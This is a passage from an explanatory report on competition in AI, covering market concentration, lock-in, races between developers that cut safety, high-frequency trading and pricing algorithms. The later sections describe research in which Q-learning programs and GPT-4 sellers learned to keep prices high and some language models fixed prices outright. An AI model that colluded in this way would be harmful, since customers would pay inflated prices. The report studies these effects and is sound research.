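# Competition Between AI Developers and Algorithms: Market Power, Lock-in and Safety

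## The argument and the economics behind it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. These developers (or labs) compete for customers and for compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. Their customers also compete with each other, increasingly through software, as when one retailer's program sets prices against another's. Economists have long-standing tools for analysing both kinds of rivalry. AI safety researchers worry that competition may rush a company into releasing a system before it understands what the system will do.

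An influential argument ties these rivalries together and concludes that competition in AI leads somewhere bad and hard to leave. It makes four claims:

1. AI markets concentrate, so that a few firms hold most of the business.
2. A lead becomes hard to reverse, and a firm that gets ahead stays ahead.
3. Algorithms that compete on behalf of their owners can harm everyone else.
4. Rivalry makes developers spend less on safety than they would otherwise choose.

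*Beyond Monoliths* (2025), a paper in favour of many specialised models over a few general ones, covers most of this argument. It argues that high training costs favour big companies, which expect the developer of the best general model to capture most of the market and rush products out in the hope of being that developer.

Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. A market can be concentrated without a lasting leader if three large firms hold it but change rank every year. A country can also have hundreds of banks whose customers almost never move their accounts, which is lock-in without concentration. Harm from algorithms requires neither a very large firm nor a permanent leader. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of four language models as rival sellers in a simulated market, cites experiments in which learning programs and language-model agents reached prices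 above the competitive level without communicating.

Having fewer firms usually means more market power, which is bad for customers, but it may also slow the race and so reduce the neglect of safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates this with a model in which two rival labs would each devote 11 percent of their compute to making models more capable, three labs 50 percent (a figure Gan assumes), and four labs 95 percent, the most the model allows. The share rises because each lab counts only its own part of the danger it creates, and each added rival is one more company to take the prize from. The steep rise depends on the assumption that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs can slow down as their number grows, though total risk still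 rises in the cases Gan computes.

Measures meant to make AI development safer can also concentrate power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership that could eventually absorb the private frontier projects, and acknowledges that reducing their number from about four to about one would concentrate power further. Competition law can in turn hinder safety work, since it exists to stop rivals from coordinating. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) calls for developers to work together on safety, and quotes Anthropic's request that regulators clarify which kinds of coordination the law permits.

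### Measuring market power and concentration

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above the cost of serving one more customer without losing its business. Abba Lerner, then a graduate student, proposed the best-known measure of it in 1934:

L = (P − MC) / P

P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. A firm that sells at marginal cost scores 0, and a firm that charges $10 for something that costs $4 to supply scores 0.6. For a profit-maximising firm, the index also equals one divided by the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage of sales the firm loses when it raises its price by one percent. When customers have no alternatives, elasticity is low and the markup is high.

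The US government used this formula in court against Kodak in 1995, as Elzinga and Mills describe in *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power*. The government's expert estimated an elasticity of 2 for Kodak's film, which gives an index of 0.5 and a price of twice marginal cost. The court did not accept this as proof of market power, because Kodak had enormous expenses that short-run marginal cost leaves out.

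The same difficulty is acute in AI. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens (the word fragments the industry uses to measure text), pays $4 in running costs, and sells 100 million of these million-token units. It earns $600 million above its running costs. If the model cost $600 million to train, the developer has a markup of 0.6 but no profit.

Outsiders also rarely know the marginal cost. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, infers it from a rival's price. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek then offered its own reasoning model at $0.55. Du concludes that the higher price reflected market power rather than cost. That conclusion follows only if the two models cost about the same to run and DeepSeek was covering its costs.

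Concentration is easier to calculate. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared market shares, in percentage points. For three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent:

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. The US Department of Justice's *Applying the Merger Guidelines* sets the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800, and presumes a merger illegal if it adds more than 100 points in such a market. A merger of the two smaller firms in the example would add 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200 points. It would also reduce the number of firms from three to two, a change that sharply slows the race in Gan's model.

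Du calculates that the index for sales of language-model output fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, and describes the market as now only moderately concentrated. But that description relies on a threshold of 2,500 that US agencies have dropped, and a score of 2,086 is highly concentrated by the current standard. The market shares behind these figures also warrant some caution, because Du's datasets record prices and model characteristics, not sales.

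The index also measures concentration at a single point in time, which on its own is very little evidence of whether a lead lasts. A market with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent scores 3,800 whether the same firm has led for a decade or the leader changes every year. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, therefore proposes a dashboard that adds entry, innovation, changes of rank, switching and access to key inputs to the usual measure of market power.

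### Why a lead might last

Economies of scale exist when average cost falls as output grows, usually because a large fixed cost is spread over more sales. In the example above, the $600 million training run adds $6 to the cost of each unit sold. For a rival with the same training bill and three times the sales, training adds only $2 per unit, so the rival can charge less.

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, distinguishes direct effects (a telephone is more useful when more people have one) from indirect ones (a popular computer attracts more software, which makes the computer worth buying). Data feedback resembles both, but it works through the developer, who uses data from the product's use to improve it, which then attracts more use. The feedback depends on the developer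 being able to learn something new from the data.

Switching costs are what a customer loses in money, time or stored data by changing supplier. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an AI example. Providers can keep parts of a customer's earlier requests in memory, which makes repeated work cheaper. A customer who leaves has to rebuild that store elsewhere, so switching can get harder even while the price per token falls.

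Tipping happens when a small lead grows by itself until one product holds most of the market. Suppose two chat products are equally good, and each is worth an extra dollar to a user for every ten percent of people who use it. At a 50–50 split, newcomers are indifferent. At 60–40, the larger product is worth $2 more, so newcomers choose it and the gap widens. At 90–10, the smaller product would have to be more than $8 better to attract anyone. This stage is called lock-in, when a product keeps its market position even if rivals offer something as good or better.

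Economists disagree about how often real markets lock in. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which some economists think stayed in use despite a better layout only because typists had already learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis contested that history. Liebowitz also doubts that network effects matter much in general, which Klemperer considers a minority view.

Switching costs also work against the market leader. A firm with many captive customers profits most by charging them a high price, which lets an entrant win new customers cheaply. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, and it tends to make market shares more equal. Customer lock-in therefore does not prove that the market will tip toward one firm.

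Firms that expect lock-in compete hardest before it happens, with introductory offers and prices below cost. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, observe that this "competition for the market" can be fiercer than ordinary competition. This competition also connects the durability of a lead with safety, because developers who believe an early lead will last will race for it just as hard whether or not they are right.

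### Speed against care

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. Suppose that two developers, A and B, share a market worth $12 billion. At equal speed each gets $6 billion. If one rushes while the other takes care, the one that rushes gets $10 billion and the other $2 billion. But each developer that rushes also inflicts an expected loss of $3 billion on *both* companies, through accidents, public distrust and new regulation. The payoffs, in billions of dollars, are then:

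| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | A 6, B 6 | A −1, B 7 |
| A rushes | A 7, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

Whatever B does, rushing wins A $4 billion of the market and adds $3 billion to its expected losses. So A rushes, B does the same, and both end up with nothing, when each could have had $6 billion if neither had rushed. A's rushing also costs B $7 billion, which A has no reason to count. The table leaves out harm to the public.

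Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) analyse the problem in these terms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They say a developer "cooperates" if it keeps investing an acceptable amount in safety and "defects" if it does not, so two developers can cooperate and still compete hard on everything else. They also point out that a price war traps companies in the same way but benefits customers. A race that cuts safety is different because outsiders bear part of the harm.

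The simple game leaves out repetition. If A and B compete again with every generation of models, each can threaten to rush in all later rounds if the other rushes once. A developer that rushes then earns $7 billion once and nothing afterwards, instead of the $6 billion it would earn each round by taking care. If it thinks the chance of each further round is above one in seven, it expects to earn more by taking care, provided that each developer can see what the other is doing.

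With lock-in, the threat of retaliation no longer deters rushing. If A's first rush secures $10 billion of the market in every later round, A can go back to taking care and still collect $7 billion a round while B rushes in retaliation. Askell and colleagues think very rapid progress has a similar effect, because it makes development more like a game that the companies play once. But they also note that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is, so a secure leader may be more careful.

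Liability can make rushing unprofitable. If a developer that rushed expected courts to make it pay another $2 billion, rushing would cost $5 billion to gain $4 billion, and both developers would take care. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that lawsuits can push developers towards safer practice in this way, though it treats them as secondary to regulation. But a company cannot pay out more than it has, so once the possible damage exceeds everything it owns, further precautions save it no money. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) compares what AI firms could pay with the estimated $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States.

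Customers who want safety can also remove the dilemma. If enough of them stayed with the careful developer, its rival would win only $8 billion by rushing, the gain would shrink to $2 billion, and rushing would not pay. But customers would need to know which product is safer. Askell and colleagues doubt that many can tell, and people who never bought the product may be harmed anyway. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early. In Askell and colleagues' account, the most plausible reason they don't race to the bottom is that regulation, liability and customers together make unsafe drugs expensive for the company that sells them.

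The $4 billion reward for speed is an assumption. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many industries they do better than the pioneers. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios.

### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

Few people defend all four claims. Economists who study market structure mostly argue about concentration and tipping, as Korinek and Vipra do for frontier models in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). AI safety researchers focus on the race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that when one company cuts testing to launch sooner, the others have to follow, and all end up in much the same positions with less safety than they wanted.

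The developers largely agree. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, and OpenAI has acknowledged that many companies feel unable to wait because a competitor might launch first. In July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies petitioned for a way to slow development jointly, Axios ran the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Developers and their employees know this pressure first-hand, but it is also convenient for a company to believe that nobody can slow down alone.

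Most doubts about the argument concern concentration and lock-in. *AI and the Economy* (2026) accepts that AI creates strong incentives towards scale, but argues that new firms have kept displacing dominant ones throughout economic history. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report frequent turnover among the leading models and find that no single model dominates every use. They also find that most firms concentrate their use on one model, so individual customers may switch models less readily than the turnover suggests.

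Fewer people deny that rivalry puts pressure on safety, but some think the industry could relieve that pressure. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expects developers to want to avoid an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the backlash that would follow. The participant suggests that developers set up a jointly owned insurer and use it to police one another.

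This report tests these claims against ten cases. Trading algorithms, pricing algorithms and language models that compete for an audience show what happens when software does the competing. Frontier models, the chips and cloud services they run on, and search engines show whether markets concentrate and leads last. The other four cases concern the race between developers: AI that does AI research, mathematical models of rival developers, safety commitments under commercial pressure, and the 2026 proposals to slow down together.

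## Trading algorithms that race for microseconds

High-frequency trading firms use programs that buy and sell within microseconds (millionths of a second). Part of their profit comes from reacting to public news first, and they spend heavily to be faster than each other. Exchanges record every message these programs send, so economists can measure this contest much more precisely than the rivalry between AI developers. The programs don't need to be clever, and some firms build them directly into hardware to save time. A language model takes far longer to produce one word than most of these races last.

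### How a race arises

Suppose a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index trades in New York, and a trading firm is offering to sell 1,000 of the fund's shares at $100.01 each. Then good news raises the price of S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on the same index that trade in Chicago. The fund's shares are now worth $100.05, but the firm is still offering them at $100.01. Traders call such an offer a stale quote.

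The firm reacts to the news by sending a message to cancel its offer to sell at $100.01, while other firms' programs react by sending orders to buy at that price. The exchange handles these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation arrives first, nobody profits. If a buy order arrives first, the buyer gains $40 at the firm's expense, and everyone else receives a notice that their message came too late.

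*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces the problem to continuous trading, in which an exchange accepts orders at any instant and processes them one by one. Under that rule, a lead of a billionth of a second gives a trader the same advantage as a lead of a minute. Nobody in the example has private information. Even if ten firms with identical equipment received the news simultaneously, the exchange would still have to process one firm's order first.

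With ten equally fast firms, the one that made the offer would cancel in time in an average of one race in ten, so it would lose an average of $36 of the $40 per race. To cover such losses, it would widen its spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices. Ordinary investors pay that spread when they trade.

### Spending that cancels out

Budish and colleagues estimated that the trade between S&P 500 futures and the matching fund was worth about $75 million a year. If ten equally fast firms shared that sum, each would collect $7.5 million. If any of them could buy a faster connection for $5 million a year, a firm that bought one alone would win every race and take the whole $75 million, so all ten would buy it. Each would then be back to winning one race in ten and would keep $2.5 million. This is another prisoner's dilemma, over equipment instead of haste. Together the firms would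 spend $50 million a year without changing how often each one wins, but a firm that refused to pay would win nothing.

Firms have paid for very small gains in speed. In 2010 Spread Networks completed a $300 million fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York that cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon carried messages even faster.

Budish and colleagues found that competition mainly shortened the time available to collect this profit, whereas in most markets it would gradually shrink the profit itself. The median opportunity between the Chicago futures and the New York fund lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the typical profit hardly changed. Customers benefit from a price war, but investors gained almost nothing from the extra speed, because a price that adjusts in 7 milliseconds is no more useful to someone saving for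 retirement than one that adjusts in 97.

### Measuring the races in London

For years nobody could count these races, because researchers only had an exchange's list of offers, which the losers' failed orders never change. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the complete messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the failure notices. The UK's financial regulator obtained them under its legal powers. There are about 2.2 billion messages, covering the 350 largest companies on the exchange over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015.

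The researchers counted a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same stock at the same price, some trying to trade and perhaps others trying to cancel an order. At least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second to be a reaction to the first. The researchers set that limit by adding the time the exchange took to report the first message's outcome, typically 150 microseconds, to the fastest reaction they had observed from any trader, 29 microseconds. They capped the total at 500 microseconds.

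By this count, the average stock among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have landed that close together. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the wrong message won because small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order of arrival. On an average day, the races in one of these stocks lasted a total of 0.043 seconds and accounted for 22 percent of its trading volume.

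Three firms won about 55 percent of the races and six won 82 percent. Those six also accounted for most of the losses, since they were usually racing each other. No single firm dominated, as the most successful won only 21 percent. If race wins were market shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be roughly 1,300, well below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. The data cover only nine weeks, so they cannot show whether the same firms kept winning over a longer period.

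Four of the top six firms mostly traded against other firms' stale quotes, taking about five times as much in races as they offered. They most often traded against participants outside the top six, who were too slow to cancel their quotes. Aquilina and colleagues think this pattern is closer to the popular complaint that the market is rigged than to the industry's claim that such trading is a myth.

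An average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money when the researchers valued them one second later. Spread over all trading, race profits came to 0.0042%, or 42 pence on a £10,000 trade. But this adds up to about £60 million a year in UK shares. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate to roughly $5 billion a year in shares worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how strictly they define a race.

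The global figure is based on the assumption that races elsewhere take about the same share of trading as in London, although exchanges differ in their rules and in how many places the same stock is traded. It leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, so the total across all markets could be higher. It also measures the money at stake in the races, most of which moves from one trader to another. The waste to society is what firms spend trying to win that money, and the London messages don't show this spending.

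### The case for fast trading

Fast trading also has benefits. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) presents both the complaint about an arms race and the main defence, which is that fast traders are more willing to stand ready to buy and sell. This helps investors who arrive at different times trade with each other. The paper also cites evidence that high-frequency traders push prices towards their lasting level and trade against temporary pricing errors.

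Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from trading floors to computers made trading cheaper, but they point out that most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when traders were competing over milliseconds at best. The fall is therefore a much stronger argument for automation than for gaining the last few microseconds of speed. The races themselves make trading more expensive, and the researchers estimate that ending them would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent.

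### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Fast trading programs can also do harm without anyone winning a race. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones industrial average fell nearly 1,000 points and briefly lost $1 trillion in value before recovering much of the loss, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US stock and futures markets, published their joint findings that September.

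*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of the crash. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, a popular kind of S&P 500 future, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts at first. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 of them, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

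High trading volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, and the program relied on this. But in the worst 14 seconds, the fast traders were mostly selling to each other. They traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before, according to the official report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. These trades raised the volume, so the 9 percent rule made the program sell faster. Although each program was following its instructions, together they left the market with too few buyers.

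An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were almost back where they had started. Meanwhile, the disorder had spread to individual shares, with over 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those of a few minutes earlier. The agencies concluded in their report that the interaction between automated selling and algorithmic trading "can quickly erode liquidity", the ability to trade without moving the price much.

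Researchers still dispute the role of high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, with the accounts on both sides, for that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders kept trading in much the same way while prices fell, but the slower market makers, who normally buy when others sell, changed their behaviour. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts. Long-term investors were trying to sell about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors would buy, so other buyers had to take the rest, and they would do so only at a much lower price.

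This shows that the fast traders didn't panic, but they could still have done harm. They ordinarily bought just before prices rose and sold just before prices fell. On the three calmer days, they accounted for 34 percent of all buying that took up existing offers, and 58 percent of such buying immediately before a price rise. Traders who behave this way do little to support a falling market, even if they are only trading as they usually do.

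Others put the blame elsewhere. Nanex, a market data company, argues that the mutual fund's program never sent orders that would trade at once, which would make it a less likely trigger. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the program's orders did. They suspect that the usual link between E-mini prices and the matching fund broke down. The agencies drew part of the official account from an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper, so the official and academic accounts are not fully independent.

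### Changing the rules of the race

Budish and colleagues propose to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at the single price where supply meets demand. In the earlier example, the firm with the stale quote would almost always have time to cancel. A rival with a 10-microsecond advantage could exploit it only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which is one ten-thousandth of the time. If the cancellation came too late, the other firms would have to outbid each other for the shares, which would push the price towards $100.05 and let the seller keep most of the $40.

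In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues also argue that batching would make markets safer. They say firms in a continuous market have a reason to leave checks out of their code, since every check takes time, and that batching would remove that reason. They expect batching to leave more orders waiting in the market, making small flash crashes less likely. Batching probably would not have prevented the 2010 crash, though, because auctions every tenth of a second would not have stopped a program from selling for 13 minutes regardless of price.

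Speed bumps, short delays that an exchange imposes on incoming orders, are a milder remedy. If the delay applies to attempts to trade but not to cancellations, the owner of a stale quote gets a head start on cancelling it. Delaying every message equally doesn't help the owner, because the messages still arrive in the same order. The US stock exchange IEX addresses this by updating certain orders already on its book while new ones are delayed.

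IEX proposed its speed bump in 2015, and the Chicago Stock Exchange, the London Metal Exchange and others followed with their own. The SEC approved IEX's in 2016. In 2020 it rejected one from the exchange Cboe EDGA that would have slowed only traders trying to trade against existing quotes. Aquilina and colleagues saw no broad agreement among regulators on what to do. They calculated their 17 percent saving from trading under the old rules, rather than measuring it on an exchange that had changed them.

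Both the exchanges and the firms that win races have good reason to defend continuous trading. a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, which introduces a talk by Budish, explains that modern stock exchanges make money from data and speed rather than from trading fees. An exchange that ended the race would make its own fast connections less valuable. Continuous trading could therefore outlast any of the firms that now win races, even if investors would be better off with auctions.

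## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Trading programs compete harder than investors need them to, but the worry about programs that set prices for shops, petrol stations and landlords is that they compete too little and customers pay more. Pricing software is already common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, where more than a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015.

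Older pricing programs follow rules that their owners write, such as staying a cent below the cheapest rival. Newer ones learn from experience which prices earn the most. Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners. Calvano and colleagues use "collusion" more strictly, for high prices that last because any seller who cut its price would face retaliation. An owner will probably replace a program that loses money by mistakenly overcharging, but has no such reason to interfere when retaliation keeps prices high.

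### A market with two sellers

In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to supply. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, then out of every 100 potential customers the first seller serves:

q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

Here e is about 2.718, and the 1 at the end accounts for people who buy neither product. A seller that lowers its price wins some, but not all, of its rival's customers, because the products differ slightly.

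The competitive price is $1.47. When both sellers charge it, neither can earn more by changing its own price. A single company that owned both products would charge $1.92. At that price 27 of the 100 customers buy nothing, compared with 6 at the competitive price. The profits per round are roughly:

| | Seller A earns | Seller B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
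| A cuts to $1.66, B stays at $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

If the sellers competed only once, each would undercut the other's price of $1.92. But suppose they compete every round, and each values a dollar in the next round at 95 cents today. If A undercuts B, B charges $1.47 for one round, and then both return to $1.92. A earns $41 in the round when it undercuts and at most $22 in the round when B retaliates, so the two rounds are worth at most 41 + 0.95 × 22 = $62 to A. If A had kept its price at $1.92, it would have earned $34 in each round, worth 34 + 0.95 × 34 = $66, so one round of retaliation is enough to make undercutting the less profitable choice.

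### How a program learns to retaliate

Calvano and colleagues did not write retaliation into their programs. They used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, which gives 225 possible situations. It kept a table with an entry for every price in every situation, 3,375 in all. The entry Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total profit, with later rounds discounted, from charging price a in situation s. After each round the program updates one entry:

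new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The profit just earned is π, and s′ is the situation that follows. The program multiplies the highest entry for s′ by the discount factor δ, which is 0.95, and adds π. The learning rate α sets how far one result shifts the old estimate. Suppose α is 0.15 and the current entry is $600. If the program earns $34 and the highest entry for the next situation is $640, this result gives an estimate of 34 + 0.95 × 640 = $642. The entry then rises to 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × 642, or about $606.

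The program chooses prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest entry. If its rival tends to respond to a price cut with low prices of its own, the situations that follow a cut get low entries. The update rule then uses those low values to reduce the entry for cutting. Eventually that entry falls below the entry for keeping the price high, even though a cut still raises profit in the round it is made. The program can learn this without any concept of an agreement, because it treats its rival's prices as part of the situation.

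The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the programs. They measured profits on a scale from 0 percent (the competitive level) to 100 percent (what a single owner would earn):

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Profits settled between 70 and 90 percent. In the setting studied most closely, the figure was 85 percent, or about $32 a round in the table above.

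To see why prices stayed up, they forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. If both had been charging $1.78, the other program's price dropped to about $1.54 in the next round. The program that had undercut also charged a low price, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut lowered the total profit of the program that made it. The programs never retaliated permanently. Because both were still experimenting, permanent retaliation would soon have led to an endless price war.

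Calvano and colleagues also tested programs for which retaliation could not work. Programs without memory earned little more than competitive profits. When programs put a low value on the future (a discount factor of 0.35), the gain fell to 16 percent. Both results are hard to explain if the high prices were simply a failure to learn.

### Slow learning, familiar partners and crowded markets

Learning typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds. One common setting needed 850,000, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise long before learning was complete, and that firms can train programs in simulation before using them. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a more advanced learning method in the same kind of market and found that it could reach collusive prices within 50,000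 rounds, or just under six months at the same pace. But retaliation made a one-round price cut unprofitable in only 36 percent of Frick's simulations. In the rest, sellers could typically have gained only hundredths of a percent by cutting, so they had little reason to try.

Training in advance helps less than it does in chess, because each pair of programs settles on its own pattern. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

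Some researchers therefore doubt that the programs learn to deter price cuts at all. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites work in which high prices result from too little experimentation or from the learning rule itself. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) challenges the retaliation account by pairing programs from separate training runs and switching learning off. A program with a general strategy for deterring price cuts should be able to use it against an unfamiliar one. The drop to 20 percent suggests that much of what the programs learn is specific to their partner, though customers of two sellers whose programs have faced each other for years would still overpay.

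Real markets also have more sellers, and new ones arrive. The profit gain fell to 64 percent with three programs and 56 percent with four. It also fell below 60 percent when one seller entered and left at random, and in many of those sessions undercutting was profitable. These gains are still large, since people in similar experiments rarely keep prices high with three sellers and almost never with four or more, according to an early survey that Calvano and colleagues quote. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* points out that nearly all the research covers two sellers, so it is little guide to a market with twenty. Petrol stations are a more natural place to look for this effect, because many of them have only one or two competitors nearby.

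### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Germany requires stations to disclose their prices, which gives the software data to learn from and economists a record of every price change. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this record in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study how margins changed, meaning the difference between a station's price and its costs.

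Nobody publishes a list of stations that use the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017, as expected.

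Stations that buy the software may differ from the rest in other ways. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, on the theory that headquarters help pay for new technology. Two of the researchers report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) that, by this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor.

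In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. In an earlier working paper, Assad and co-authors found that in areas with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted and rose by 28 percent when both did. The later estimate, for areas with two or three stations, is almost 40 percent. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the pattern is the same in both versions. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, a lone adopter or a station without competitors should have gained too.

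Clark and Ershov add that, where every station had adopted pricing algorithms, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles the retaliation in the simulations, but it has another possible explanation. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, by Brown and MacKay (2023), shows in a model that simple programs that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even when every firm is competing. A seller gains little from a discount that its rival's software will match within minutes.

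The data also do not show which software each station bought. Two stations may have used separate programs that independently learned to avoid price cuts, or they may have bought from the same supplier and let one program set both prices. A court could treat these cases very differently.

### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without the long training that Q-learning needs, because its general training already covers a good deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for the two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each run lasted only 300 rounds. In every round, each model received its cost, both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The researchers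 did not give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival was a computer, and the two models could communicate only through their prices.

The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. One told the model not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". With the second version, prices in the last 50 rounds averaged $1.69 and profits about $29, well above the competitive $1.47 and $22. With the first, prices were higher, sometimes above the $1.92 that a single owner would charge, and profits came close to the maximum. Models given the first version also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the wording changed how much that fact influenced their pricing. A shopkeeper could easily write either version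 without thinking about competitors' profits.

The models' notes suggested that they set prices to avoid price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set prices again. This raised prices by an average of 4 cents, while sentences in favour of undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The notes therefore influenced prices, but 4 cents is a small part of the gap between $1.47 and $1.92. Only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the notes mentioned price wars.

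Retaliation was also weaker than in the Q-learning experiments. When one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other's next price was lower by an average of about 1 cent with the first instructions and 0.2 cents with the second. These averages come from ordinary price movements, so they may understate the response to a drastic cut. Still, responses this small do little to deter a seller from cutting its price. The models' predictions about a price war may have affected their prices more than their rivals' actual behavior did.

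Both models still charged more than the competitive price when one had the first instructions and the other had the second. But the one with the aggressive instructions earned more, which gives an owner a reason to rewrite the instructions and compete harder. Prices also stayed high when demand varied at random and when one product was better than the other. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first instructions and GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Prices averaged $1.79 and profits $27, so better reasoning did not bring prices down to the competitive level.

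Sellers can also avoid competing by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose how much of several goods to supply divided the market this way. Other language models have fixed prices outright when they ran simulated businesses and could message each other.

### AI traders that hold back

Learning programs can also reduce competition in financial markets, where slow learning is less of an obstacle because rounds are so short. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders who have private information about what an asset is worth. If they all trade heavily on it, the price quickly reflects it and their profit disappears, but if they all hold back, they can profit for longer at other investors' expense. The simulated traders learned to hold back, and Dou and colleagues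 found two ways this happened.

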